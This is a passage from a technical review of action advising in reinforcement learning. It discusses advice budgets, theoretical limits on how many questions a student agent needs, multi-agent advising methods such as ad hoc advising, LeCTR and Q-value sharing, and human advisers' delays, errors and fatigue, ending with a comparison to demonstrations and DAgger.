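Students that use less advice don't always learn better. In the grid world with a budget of 50,000 suggestions, students using state novelty took the least advice and did worse than those using advice novelty. The advice-novelty students also took more advice than those using uncertainty, and learned better.

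Excessive caution can leave the whole budget unused. Shihab and colleagues' student asks only if the estimated value of an answer, minus a margin for error, is at least the penalty for asking. The margin their theory requires was about 2.14, more than any answer could be worth in that task, so the student never asked. The useful results came from a much smaller margin, which the theory doesn't cover. The student also asked less as the penalty rose, from about four questions per episode with no penalty to about one every two episodes at 0.01 and none at 0.05.

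In another of their tests, by contrast, the student asked roughly 90 questions even though it could already solve the task alone. None of the rules in the MinAtar comparison depends on the remaining budget, so a student with 250,000 suggestions asks just as readily as one with 50,000 until the smaller budget runs out.

### How many questions does a learner need?

If the student only has to copy the teacher, a small budget can be enough. In a task with a table of states and a teacher that always gives the same advice in the same state, a student that remembers all the advice needs one question per state, or 49 questions in the 50-state chain. Zhan and Taylor's students received 1,000 suggestions and still had a lot to learn, because they used each one only to update a Q-value.

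A similar argument works without a table if the student knows that the teacher follows one of $N$ possible policies. The student asks only when the remaining policies disagree about what to do. Every answer rules out at least one of them, so the student needs at most $N - 1$ questions and never acts differently from the teacher. If every answer rules out half of the remaining policies, about $\log_2 N$ questions are enough. With 1,000 possible policies, the student would need at most 999 questions in the first case and about 10 in the second. For a deep network there is no short list of possible policies, so any such limit needs further assumptions about how well answers in one state predict answers in another.

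These limits apply to a student that learns only by imitation. A student that also learns from rewards might need to ask fewer questions, or none, but Zhan and Taylor left that analysis to future work. They mention a related model by Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill (2013), in which a learner can consult a given policy whenever necessary, but object that the model doesn't account for the learner's own behavior.

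Shihab and colleagues prove three results that come closer to action advising, each under strong assumptions. One limits the harm from following advice when the student accepts a suggestion only if a cautious estimate of its value is within $\epsilon$ of the most optimistic estimate for any action. If those estimates are valid, each accepted suggestion loses at most $\epsilon$, so 1,000 of them with $\epsilon = 0.01$ lose at most 10 points.

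That guarantee also assumes that advice doesn't spoil the student's own learning, which is hard to ensure because advice changes the experience the student learns from. In a test on a simple chain, the reward lost through the student's own choices over $T$ steps grew roughly in proportion to $T^{0.72}$ without advice and $T^{0.98}$ with it. At those rates, training ten times as long multiplies the loss by about 5 without advice and by over 9 with it. The condition required for the guarantee still held, but only in a weak form.

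Another result concerns when to ask. If the student's estimate of an answer's value is never wrong by more than $\beta_t$ at step $t$, the student never asks a question whose answer is worth less than the penalty for asking. It also loses at most $2\sum_t \beta_t$ compared with a rule that knows the true value of every answer. This result holds only until the budget runs out, and it doesn't account for the value of saving a question for later, which is the central problem with a fixed budget.

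The third result limits the number of questions directly. Let $\Phi_0$ be the total benefit that advice could still provide at the start, and suppose that each question uses up at least $d$ of it on average. If nothing else increases the remaining benefit, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of questions}] \le \frac{\Phi_0}{d}$$

For example, if advice could add 100 points in total, a correct answer uses up 2 points, a wrong answer uses up none, and 80% of answers are correct, then each question uses up an average of $d = 1.6$ points and the student asks at most 62.5 questions on average. If only 50% of answers are correct, the limit rises to 100. It is hard to find a measure of remaining benefit that behaves this way, and Shihab and colleagues say that the result is not a general limit on questions.

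If an answer is right with probability $\eta$, improves each later choice by $g$ points and applies $m$ times, it is worth about $\eta m g$ minus the penalty for asking. Before that penalty, an answer that is right 80% of the time and gains 2 points is worth 1.6 points if the student uses it once, and 80 points if the student uses it 50 times. The value of a larger budget therefore depends heavily on how the student uses the advice it already has.

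## Can agents advise one another when none is an expert?

Agents that all start untrained can still help one another, because each explores different situations and learns some of them better than its teammates do. In simulated robot soccer, a team whose members advised one another eventually scored more often than a team without advice, and used less than 40% of its advice budget. The gains are usually modest, though. When teammates need to do different things, an agent that recommends its own best action can make the team perform worse.

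### Roles that change from state to state

In 2017, da Silva and colleagues argued that a learner can usefully advise another learner when it has already explored a state that is new to its teammate, has been practising for longer, or has a learning algorithm better suited to the task. The same agent can be the teacher in one state and the student in the next, or advise a teammate while asking for help itself.

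The usual measure of a state's importance, the range of the agent's Q-values there, becomes unreliable when no agent is an expert. A wide range may only mean that the agent got lucky once. For example, if all its estimates start at 0 and its learning rate is 0.1, a single lucky goal from long range puts its estimate for shooting 0.1 above those for all other actions.

Each agent has two budgets, one for the advice it receives and one for the advice it gives. *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combines them into one, on the grounds that sending any message drains a wireless sensor's battery.

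### Ad hoc advising

Da Silva, Glatt and Costa call their method ad hoc advising, because a student and its advisers pair up for only one step. Let $n(s)$ be the number of times an agent has visited state $s$, and $I(s)$ the range of its Q-values there. The student asks with probability $(1+v_a)^{-\sqrt{n(s)}}$, the rule that Zhu and colleagues later used in their work on reusing advice. A teammate answers with probability

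$$P_{\text{give}}(s) = 1-(1+v_g)^{-\sqrt{n(s)}\,I(s)}$$

where the visit count and the Q-values are the teammate's own. The constants $v_a$ and $v_g$ were 0.5 and 1.5 in the soccer tests.

A student asks every teammate in reach for advice. Each teammate that answers suggests the action it would take itself and uses one suggestion from its giving budget. The student follows the majority, and its asking budget falls by one no matter how many teammates answered. If nobody answers, the student acts as usual and its asking budget stays the same.

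For example, a student that has visited a state four times asks with probability $1.5^{-2}$, or 44%. Three possible advisers would respond as follows:

| Adviser's visits | Range of its Q-values | Chance of answering |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4 | 84% |
| 25 | 0.04 | 17% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 52% |

The last adviser has no more experience of the state than the student, yet it answers about half the time because the rule doesn't compare their experience. The rule also depends on the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten would raise the second adviser's chance of answering from 17% to 84%.

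A second version works for agents without Q-values. It replaces $\sqrt{n(s)}\,I(s)$ with the base-2 logarithm of the number of visits.

### Results in robot soccer

In the test, three attackers learned to score against a skilled goalkeeper over 5,000 training episodes, with both budgets set at 1,000. The table shows the share of evaluation games in which they scored, and the same figure for a team without advice, over 50 runs.

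| Method | Significant difference from no advice | Budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc advising with Q-values | Better from episode 1,400 to the end | Under 40% |
| Ad hoc advising with visits only | Better in episodes 1,400–1,900 and after 4,000 | Part |
| Importance advising | Worse in episodes 100–750 | All |
| Sharing successful episodes | Better in episodes 600–800 | All, within 80 episodes |

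The advantage at the end was small, roughly 6% according to *An Advising Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (da Silva, Glatt and Costa, 2017), a shorter paper on the visits-only version.

The proof that finite advice leaves a student's final performance unchanged applies only to a single student in an environment whose rules stay fixed. In a team, each agent's teammates are part of its environment and keep changing, so early advice could lead the team to settle on a different way of playing and gain a lasting advantage.

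Importance advising probably did badly partly because its threshold was only 0.01 in a game where a goal is worth 1 point. The single lucky shot described above would reach ten times that threshold, so beginners advised one another almost indiscriminately. A higher threshold might have done less harm. Adding one trained agent to the team didn't solve the problem, because the two beginners kept giving bad advice.

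When students also announced their intended actions, ad hoc advising produced the same learning with fewer suggestions. With importance advising, the announcements made the budget last longer, but this prolonged the bad advice, and the team performed worse than it had without announcements.

### Teams with deep networks

İlhan and colleagues extended the idea in 2019 to agents with deep Q-networks, using random network distillation in place of visit counts. An agent asks for advice when its novelty score for a state is above 10, and a teammate can answer only if its own score for that state is below 3. The teammate then gives advice either every time (early advising) or only in important states.

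Two teams of three agents had to cover three landmarks on a 10 × 10 grid as quickly as possible. One team combined an untrained agent with two that had trained for 10,000 and 20,000 episodes. In the other, each agent had trained for 10,000 episodes on a different layout of the grid.

In the first team, advice made almost no difference. After 10,000 more episodes, the team scored 0.87 of the maximum without advice and between 0.86 and 0.88 with it. The study compared each of two advising rules against no advice at six budgets and four points in time, on two measures. Only one of the 96 comparisons was statistically significant, fewer than the five or so expected by chance.

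In the second team, early advising with 5,000 suggestions per agent increased the area under the learning curve by 7% and raised the final score from 0.86 to 0.89. Importance advising hardly helped. İlhan and colleagues suggest that early advice worked because all three agents began with moderate knowledge, so most suggestions were useful. They also point out that an agent's experience depends on the teammates it had at the time, which a novelty score doesn't reflect. An agent may know a state well and still give advice that suited only its old team.

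These results come from ten runs per method in one small game. They support the use of advice between agents that have practised in different conditions, but provide little evidence about teams in which every agent starts untrained.

### Learning what to advise

All the methods described so far assume that a good action for the adviser is also good for the student. Suppose two agents in a corridor earn a point only if they reach opposite ends. An agent that has learned to go right will advise its teammate to go right too, and the team will earn nothing.

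*Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduces LeCTR, a method in which two agents learn what to advise as well as when. Each agent learns three policies: one for the task, one for deciding whether to ask for advice and one for giving it. The advising policy takes in the student's observation and both agents' Q-values for it. It can suggest any of the student's actions, including ones the adviser wouldn't take, or give no advice.

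In each round of training, the agents learn the task from scratch using their current advising policies, and the system then improves those policies according to how well the advice worked. This resembles training a single expert to teach, except that both agents start every round as beginners.

The choice of advising reward matters a great deal. If it is simply the team's reward, advisers learn to dictate the best action at every step. The team then scores well during training but plays badly once the advice stops. Omidshafiei and colleagues therefore tried six rewards meant to reflect the student's learning. The best one gives the adviser and the student 1 point each if, after an advised step, the student's highest Q-value is above a threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise:

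$$r_{\text{advice}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \max_a Q_{\text{student}}(s,a) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is an odd measure of learning, since a student that merely overestimates how well it will do also earns the point. But the more obvious measure, the actual improvement in the team's performance, was too noisy and required extra games after every suggestion.

The table shows the final value of the agents' policies, with the area under the learning curve in brackets. Hallway is the corridor task, and Room is a wider version of it. In the repeated game, two agents choose between two actions five times. Early and importance advising had the benefit of teammates already trained to expert level.

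| Method | Repeated game | Hallway | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 2.75 (272) | 0.56 (36) | 0.42 (22) |
| Early advising | 0.45 (45) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Importance advising | 0.45 (45) | 0.67 (39) | 0.57 (48) |
| Ad hoc advising with Q-values | 1.88 (184) | 0.49 (26) | 0.39 (26) |
| LeCTR, rewarded for actual improvement | 4.16 (405) | 0.25 (21) | 0.11 (6) |
| LeCTR, final version | 4.52 (443) | 0.77 (71) | 0.68 (79) |

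Constant advice from an expert was worse than no advice in all three games, so being an expert in one role doesn't make an agent a good adviser for another. LeCTR also worked when the two agents used the same action numbers for different directions, while the performance of importance advising fell to zero.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward LeCTR. Omidshafiei and colleagues chose its reward using these same games, and in Hallway the other five rewards all did worse than no advice. The areas also don't account for the many rounds of training that the advising policies needed. However, advising policies trained on one version of Room raised the area from 24 to 68 in a mirrored version, so a team could reuse trained policies across several closely related tasks.

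LeCTR has no fixed budget, but it can apply a penalty for each piece of advice. With no penalty, the two agents in Hallway advised each other to go in opposite directions. With a penalty of 0.5, one agent took the lead and the other mostly stopped giving advice.

*Learning Hierarchical Teaching Policies for Cooperative Agents* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2019) adapted the approach to deep networks. A deep network trains on batches that mix recent and old experience, so it is hard to tell which suggestion caused an improvement. The paper's method, HMAT, makes temporary copies of the agents' policies and trains them only on the latest advised episode. The copies then play without advice, and their performance determines the adviser's reward. The adviser suggests intermediate goals that each take several steps to reach, so it has fewer decisions to learn.

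Kim and colleagues report that HMAT improves learning in large tasks where earlier methods fail, including when teammates have different sets of actions. Both methods handle only two agents, and they need more computation than a simple formula because they play extra practice games to judge advice.

### Sharing Q-values when partners keep changing

Even advice that suits the student's role can mislead the student if its partners are still learning. Suppose two predators are trying to trap prey. One advises the other to move up, because that worked when a partner closed in from the left. If the partner now comes from the right, the same move may let the prey escape. What the student learns from the move also depends on what its partners happened to do.

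Zhu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *A Q-values Sharing Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning under Budget Constraint*, propose sending a Q-value along with the action. In their partaker-sharer framework, the student (the "partaker") asks with the same probability as in ad hoc advising, and also sends the number of times it has updated each action's Q-value in that state. A teammate (the "sharer") looks at its own highest-valued action $a^*$ and answers only if

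$$m_{\text{sharer}}(s,a^*) \cdot \frac{I(s)}{I(s)+1} > m_{\text{partaker}}(s,a^*)$$

where $m$ is the number of updates and $I(s)$ is the range of the sharer's Q-values. If the student has updated that action's value three times, a teammate with a range of 0.5 needs at least 10 updates to answer, and one with a range of 0.1 needs at least 34. This is the comparison of experience that ad hoc advising lacks.

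The sharer sends the action, the action's Q-value and its own confidence (the left-hand side of the inequality). The student replaces its own estimate with the shared one and takes whichever action now looks best. The student therefore keeps what the sharer learned over many visits, whereas a suggested action would give it only one more experience.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a hybrid that shared Q-values but kept ad hoc advising's rules for when to communicate, which helps separate the effect of message content from that of timing. In a task where four predators had to surround their prey, predators using the hybrid caught it much faster than those using action advice, so content mattered. Timing also mattered in robot soccer with budgets of 150, where players with the hybrid exhausted their budgets before episode 2,000 and did significantly worse than players with the full framework.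 Each player in the full framework shared only about 125 Q-values in 10,000 episodes.

In a third game, where two agents had to cover two landmarks, action advice with a budget of 3,000 performed about the same as no communication. With a budget of 1,500 it performed significantly worse, probably because the agents used up the budget before they had much worth sharing.

Sharing Q-values doesn't solve the problem of partners changing their behavior, because the values also reflect how the partners used to behave. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that in a task with random rewards or fast-changing values, a bad estimate could take a long time to correct. Their agents also had to be interchangeable, with the same rewards and same kind of Q-table. This excludes people and agents with different roles, like those in the corridor.

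### Choosing among several advisers

Ad hoc advising and the version by İlhan and colleagues both settle disagreements by majority vote. But both were tested only in teams of three, where a student gets at most two answers. Two answers either agree or tie, so these experiments can't show whether voting works.

In principle, voting helps when advisers are usually right and make different mistakes. If three advisers choose between two actions and each is independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. Agents that learned together probably share many mistakes, so voting would help them less. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest that a student could instead learn a score for each adviser.

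In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (December 2025), Mesto and Cruz trained five teachers to reach the same corner of a small grid. The teachers had different rewards for reaching the goal and different penalties for each step. The student always consulted the teacher with the highest total reward so far. Mesto and Cruz varied how often the teachers were available and how often they were right, and ran each of the 25 combinations 50 times.

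| Teacher | Reward at the goal | Penalty per step |
|---|---|---|
| High reward | 100 | 0.1 |
| Low penalty | 10 | 0.01 |
| Balanced | 10 | 0.1 |
| High penalty | 10 | 1 |
| Conservative | 5 | 0.05 |

Students chose the conservative teacher 93.16% of the time and the high-reward teacher 1.49% of the time. Mesto and Cruz conclude that agents prefer consistent, cautious advice. They explain that a beginner often fails, so a teacher with small step penalties builds up a better total early on, and the student keeps returning to it.

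That explanation doesn't fit the paper's own table. The low-penalty teacher has a smaller penalty and a larger goal reward than the conservative one, so it should have the better total whether the student succeeds or fails. Something else must have contributed. The teachers also differed in where they started training and how much they explored, and a running total favors whichever teacher the student is using when it begins to succeed.

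The conservative teacher's advice was also probably no more cautious than the others'. The shortest route to the corner is the best policy under all five reward schemes, so well-trained teachers should give much the same advice. The study reports which teachers the students chose in this experiment, but not whether the choice helped them learn.

In a second experiment, the goal moved every ten episodes and the student consulted the teacher trained for the nearest goal. Advice helped only when teachers were available and correct at least 60% of the time. That threshold partly reflects the design, in which a wrong teacher always suggested the worst possible action. The study reports an average reward of 9.23 and a success rate of 85% with perfect teachers. These figures can't describe the same episodes, because reaching the goal earns 10 points, so an 85% success rate allows an average of at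 most 8.5.

The finding about low-reward teachers therefore applies to one selection rule in one small grid, with students that stored their Q-values in a table and teachers that had finished learning. Still, it shows that a running total of rewards can keep a student with one adviser for reasons mostly unrelated to the quality of the advice. This could be a more serious problem when all the agents are still learning, since the best adviser early on may not stay the best.

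## What changes when the adviser is a person?

Most experiments with a fixed advice budget use a trained agent or a scripted program as the teacher, even when the aim is to save a person's effort. Amir and colleagues, for example, had human teachers in mind but tested with programs. Other experiments have used people, though without a budget. In a simple task they understood, people gave accurate advice, and they found it less frustrating to suggest actions than to criticise them. But they answered late, made mistakes in particular places and sometimes gave less advice as a session went on. No study appears to have given people a hard limit on suggestions and compared ways of using them.

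### Which assumptions fail

The teacher in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* had trained for 10 million steps, more than three times as long as its student's whole session. It could have advised at every step with little extra computation, so its budget of 10,000 suggestions mainly stood in for a limit that a person would have. Putting a person in its place breaks several assumptions:

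- A person has no Q-values. They may sense that a moment is dangerous, but they can't check whether the best and worst actions are more than 200 points apart.
- They answer late. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it made roughly 6 to 24 choices in that time.
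- They make mistakes, and probably not at random.
- They get tired. At one suggestion every half second, 10,000 suggestions take 83 minutes without a break. The 250,000 in the larger MinAtar budget would take about 35 hours.
- Their response depends on what they have just seen the student do. A trained teacher with a fixed policy recommends the same action in a given state every time.

### Suggesting the next action or judging the last one

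Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of teaching a Q-learning agent in Mountain Car. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning took part. Ten suggested the next action (left or right), and the other ten marked the last action as good or bad. At each step they had half a second to press a key if they wanted to. Each person taught for one episode and stopped when they thought the car had learned the task or when they no longer wanted to continue.

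The table shows the averages from this trial, as given in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a paper by the same researchers.

| | Suggesting actions | Judging actions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps with a response | 47.3% | 26.9% |
| Share of responses that were correct | 94.9% | 48.5% |

The judgements were no more accurate than a coin toss. Bignold and colleagues think this is mostly because of delay, since a late key press counts towards the following step. In Mountain Car the best action usually stays the same from one step to the next, so a late suggestion is probably still right. Early in training, however, the agent's actions change almost at random, so a late "good" may reward a bad action. Errors in the suggestions fit this explanation, because they were most common where the best direction changes.

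People who judged actions also gave mostly positive marks (66%). If each mark counted against a budget, approving actions would use most of it.

The gap in accuracy is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in how often people responded is less certain, with a p-value of 0.11. Bignold and colleagues count it as significant, but only because they set their threshold at 0.1146, the p-value of another of their results. They report an average of 9.15 advised steps across the two groups, so the accuracy figures are based on few decisions per person. Most people in both groups said they were happy with the amount of time they had spent.

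An accuracy of 95% is probably close to a best case. The solution is simply to keep accelerating in the direction the car is already moving, and the researchers explained this to everyone beforehand. The trial therefore tested whether people can apply a known rule quickly, which is much easier than working out good advice in an unfamiliar task. It also didn't measure how much the advice helped the student learn.

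### Spoken advice and frustration

In *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018), 24 people who were not machine learning experts taught two agents to rescue an injured person from a simulated radiation leak. They taught one agent by saying "up", "down", "left" or "right", and the other by praising or criticising its actions in their own words.

People gave about the same number of instructions to both agents. The agent that received directions took less time to train, finished the task in fewer steps and earned more reward. People also found it less frustrating and more intelligent. Some of its advantage may come from advice reuse rather than the kind of input, because Krening designed only this agent to keep following a direction for several steps and to repeat it on later visits to the same states.

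Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, looked at how a student's response to advice affects its teacher. People used arrow keys to guide an agent through a maze in the building game Minecraft, where they could see only part of the map. One group of 24 taught in a maze without hazards, and another group of 30 taught in a maze with water that ended the attempt. Everyone taught four versions of the agent:

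- One followed each suggestion for one step.
- One followed it for five steps, unless the person interrupted.
- One waited two seconds before following it.
- One followed it only 60% of the time.

The unreliable agent took more steps, earned less reward and frustrated people most. It also received more advice than the others. A student that ignores 40% of suggestions uses up a budget faster, because it needs about 1.7 suggestions, on average, for each one it follows. Deep learning students that override their teacher when their confidence estimates are high could waste a person's suggestions in the same way.

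When the agent followed each piece of advice for five steps, people had to give less advice in the maze with water, but not in the other maze. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that people were pressing keys partway through the five steps to change the agent's direction. They recommend a short delay before the agent responds because it improved the experience for teachers, but the delayed agent took much longer to train in the maze with water.

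In the maze without hazards, people gave less advice to the agents they taught in the second half of the session, except to the unreliable one. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to fatigue or loss of interest. People may instead have learned which suggestions they could leave out. The data can't separate these explanations, which have opposite implications for a budget because a practised teacher saves suggestions for the moments when the student needs help, while a tired one misses those moments.

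### People teaching robots

In a thesis, Suay (2016) tested human guidance on a humanoid robot that had to move objects from a table into cups. An experienced teacher rewarded the robot's actions and could also narrow its next choice to a few actions. This guidance shortened training, especially in the version of the task with more states, and allowed the teacher to reduce their involvement sooner. The results are averages of only three trials per condition.

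Suay then asked inexperienced people to teach a robot to catch objects, using this method and two others. Learning from rewards and guidance seemed promising, but the robot learned so slowly that the method was hard to use. In a simulated soccer game, Suay found that 20 recorded episodes of human play improved a student's final performance, no matter which of three people with different skill levels had played them. Because these people gave whole demonstrations, the result is little help in judging how skilled someone must be to give good single suggestions.

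### Programs that imitate human advisers

Comparing many kinds of adviser takes a lot of people, so researchers often simulate the advisers. They usually set how often a program gives advice and how often that advice is right. Frazier and Riedl (2019) chose this approach in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice* because they needed large samples and couldn't control the frequency or accuracy of advice from real people.

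Frazier and Riedl's student had to cross a Minecraft map where many places look alike. The simulated adviser offered advice 5% or 1% of the time, and its accuracy was either 100% or 50%. Students learned faster with more frequent and more accurate advice, but even the least accurate advice was better than none. The "50%" adviser may have been right more than half the time, because it was made inaccurate by having it sometimes suggest a random action, and with four actions to choose from, a random suggestion is right a quarter of the time. If it did this half the time, it was right in about 62% of cases.

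Students also used more advice than most people would give. With the more frequent adviser, they used about 75 pieces per episode, or nearly 19,000 over 250 episodes.

Some researchers base simulated advisers on data from real people. Nguyen and colleagues used the Mountain Car figures above, but those come from ten people who already knew the solution, and the study applied them to different tasks. In 2026, Liang and Cruz still used a simulated adviser with a fixed frequency, although they acknowledge that how often people give advice varies from task to task.

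A simulated adviser can match a person's average accuracy but make its mistakes in different places. A simulated adviser that is wrong 5% of the time is usually just as likely to be wrong on an easy stretch as at a turning point. Suppose a tenth of all steps are turning points and a person makes all their mistakes there. Their overall accuracy is 95%, but they are wrong at half of the turning points. If those are also the most important states, importance advising would use the budget where the person's advice is worst.

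Simulations can also make human advice look less useful than it is. In one of Krening's tests, a program offered advice at a random 20% of steps, and the student followed each suggestion for five steps. This student did better at first than one that followed each suggestion for only one step, but ended up worse, because it kept walking into walls and the program rarely corrected it. A person watching would quickly have corrected it. When Krening instead wrote a script with two well-chosen directions, "down" and then "right", the student completed the task by the shortest route in every episode.

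Krening argues that people who cut back on advice tend to keep the most important suggestions. If so, people already do something like importance advising without Q-values. The experiment with 24 people didn't test this, since nobody had to cut back.

The two-direction script also took the student close past the radiation. A four-direction script avoided it but took two more steps and earned two fewer points of reward. A person might well prefer the safer route, and the usual measure would then count their advice as slightly wrong. Simulated advisers normally aim for the same reward as the student, so they don't reproduce such differences in preference, and they don't reproduce any frustration a person might feel.

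### Feedback that depends on the student's progress

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on how the learner has been behaving. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two runs, it either went straight through the forbidden cells ("bad"), took a safe detour ("alright") or took the shortest safe route ("good"). In the third run, every dog took the detour.

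People rated each step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (treats). The table shows their ratings for the first step of the third run, which was the same for everyone.

| Behaviour in the first two runs | Average rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step tended to earn praise from people who had seen a bad dog and criticism from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback reflects how an action compares with the student's current policy $\pi$. They model it with the advantage function:

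$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the average value of the actions the student would choose in state $s$. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10 points. If the student always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of 5 and deserves praise. Once the student has learned to take the best action, the middle one has an advantage of −5. The best action's advantage is then zero, so it no longer earns praise. The researchers' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats each piece of feedback as an estimate of this advantage. They used it to train five behaviours on a real robot.

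The model doesn't fit the ratings perfectly. A dog that takes the detour for the third time is doing what it always does, so the advantage is zero. Yet the people who rated this dog gave the lowest average rating, which was significantly below zero. Perhaps they were punishing the dog for not improving.

Feedback that depends on how far the student falls short could suit a fixed budget. If the Q-values describe the student's own policy, the advantage of the best action equals $L(s)$, the expected loss if the teacher stays silent. A person giving this feedback would therefore be estimating by eye roughly what a good advising rule should measure. They would also intervene less as the student improved, without needing a threshold.

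A student that does badly at the start could use up the advice budget, leaving nothing for rarer mistakes later. Stored feedback also goes out of date, because praise for a detour is misleading once the student has learned a shorter route. If a person gives less and less feedback, the student can't tell whether it has improved or its teacher is tired. MacGlashan and colleagues note that earlier reports of declining feedback could have either cause.

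All of this evidence comes from ratings of past actions. People who suggest actions may behave differently, because the best action in a state doesn't depend on what the student did before. Whether they choose to give advice probably does depend on the student's recent behaviour, but this experiment didn't test that.

### When the person is the student

Torrey and Taylor originally set a budget because human students have limited patience. In *Agents Teaching Humans in Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2014), Zhan, Fachantidis and colleagues followed this up by having trained agents suggest moves to people learning Pac-Man. They adapted the earlier advising rules and developed new ones for human students, and found that these could improve human learning. Some of the new rules also beat some of the original ones when one agent taught another.

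More recent work looks at people who make decisions with an AI system's help. According to the AlphaGalileo press release *AI Recommendations*, a team led by Zana Buçinca used reinforcement learning to decide how, and how much, a system should help. In online experiments with more than 1,000 participants, this improved the joint performance of people and AI more than other common kinds of support. The system held back help to keep people from relying too heavily on AI, rather than because advice was scarce.

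### The closest tests of a human budget

Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, come closest to giving a person a hard limit on advice. One of the two researchers advised a student in a 12 × 12 version of the FrozenLake game. The quota was 5% or 10% of the map, about 7 or 14 cells. The adviser rated how good or bad it would be to enter each chosen cell, and a program used the ratings to adjust the student's policy before training began.

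Over 10,000 episodes, the student earned one point each time it reached the goal. Dagenais and David also varied how much uncertainty the program assigned to the advice, where 0 means complete trust. The table shows average points over 30 runs. Without advice, the student averaged 698.

| Uncertainty | Advice on 5% of cells | Advice on 10% of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,051 | 9,768 |
| 0.2 | 5,288 | 8,538 |
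| 0.4 | 2,135 | 6,121 |
| 0.6 | 2,247 | 3,489 |
| 0.8 | 1,109 | 1,126 |

With fully trusted advice, the smaller quota added about 7,350 points and doubling it added only 1,700 more. At an uncertainty of 0.4, the smaller quota added about 1,400 points and doubling it added almost 4,000 more. So when the student gives each piece of advice less weight, the benefit of additional advice can increase at first, although the choice of cells may also have contributed. At uncertainties of 0.6 and above, the results for the two quotas did not differ significantly.

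The study is still far from a test of a typical human teacher. The adviser was a researcher who could see the whole map, and the uncertainty was a setting in the program rather than real doubt. All the advice was given before training, so delay, fatigue and the student's behaviour had no effect on it. The study also compared quotas of different sizes but did not compare ways of using the same quota.

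*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) fixes the number of demonstrations for a larger group. Each of its 26 participants first gave a robot ten successful demonstrations, chosen to help it learn as much as possible. The study then looks at whether guidance from the robot makes people better at choosing demonstrations for a similar task. This is close to the question of how to spend an advice budget, but each unit is a whole demonstration rather than a single suggestion.

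Only some of the five rules that Torrey, Taylor and their colleagues tested with programs look practical for a person. Early advising and alternating advice require only a counter. For importance advising, a person would have to rely on a sense of danger. Mistake correcting would be exhausting, because at half a second per state, a person would need about ten hours to watch as many states as it required in Amir and colleagues' Pac-Man test.

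## When is action advice better than other ways of teaching?

Action advice is most useful when the student can learn from its own rewards but keeps getting into situations that its teacher would avoid. Demonstrations are better at leading a beginner to its first reward. If the teacher is a program, it can usually supply much more than one action per query. Correcting a student in the states it reaches worked better than giving it more demonstrations in most experiments that compared the two at equal effort. The main exception is a study in which people had to give the corrections after the fact.

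| Channel | What the teacher supplies | What the student needs | What one unit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action advice | One action, in the student's current state | The same set of actions, and a reward | One suggestion, plus any watching |
| Demonstration | A whole run of the task | A record of the states and actions | One run, including setting it up |
| Correction labels | The right action for a state the student visited | A model that can learn to copy | One label, often given afterwards |
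| Reward shaping | A number for every state | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Design and tuning, then nothing per state |
| Evaluation | "Good" or "bad" | A rule for interpreting marks and silence | One judgement |
| Policy distillation | A probability for every action | Access to those probabilities | One run of the teacher's network |

### Why a student that only copies gets lost

Behavioural cloning trains a student to predict the teacher's action in each state of a recorded demonstration. It needs no reward or exploration. But the recording contains only states the teacher visited, and a good teacher rarely visits bad ones. A mistake may therefore lead the student to a state unlike any it has trained on, where it is more likely to make another.

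*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how fast these errors can build up. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, the student can lose at most 1 point per step, and it copies wrongly in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states the teacher visits. The student can then lose up to $T^2\epsilon$ points more than the teacher. If $\epsilon$ is instead the error rate in the states the student itself visits, the extra loss is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can lose if the teacher plays perfectly from then on. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the first limit is 10 points. If no single mistake loses more than 2 points, the second is 0.2 points.

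For a teacher that always takes its highest-valued action, $u$ is the largest state importance in the task, measured by the range of the teacher's Q-values. Training on the student's own states therefore has the clearest advantage when mistakes are easy to undo. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the two limits are the same.

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the method that Ross and colleagues propose, collects its training data as follows:

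1. The student trains on a few demonstrations.
2. It performs the task, choosing its own actions.
3. The teacher labels each state the student visited with the action it would have taken there.
4. The student trains again on all the labels so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

One test of DAgger used a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track, with a person supplying the steering. Extra demonstration laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all similar and showed few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario*, the teacher always jumped well before an obstacle, so a student that copied the teacher got stuck whenever it ended up right against an obstacle.

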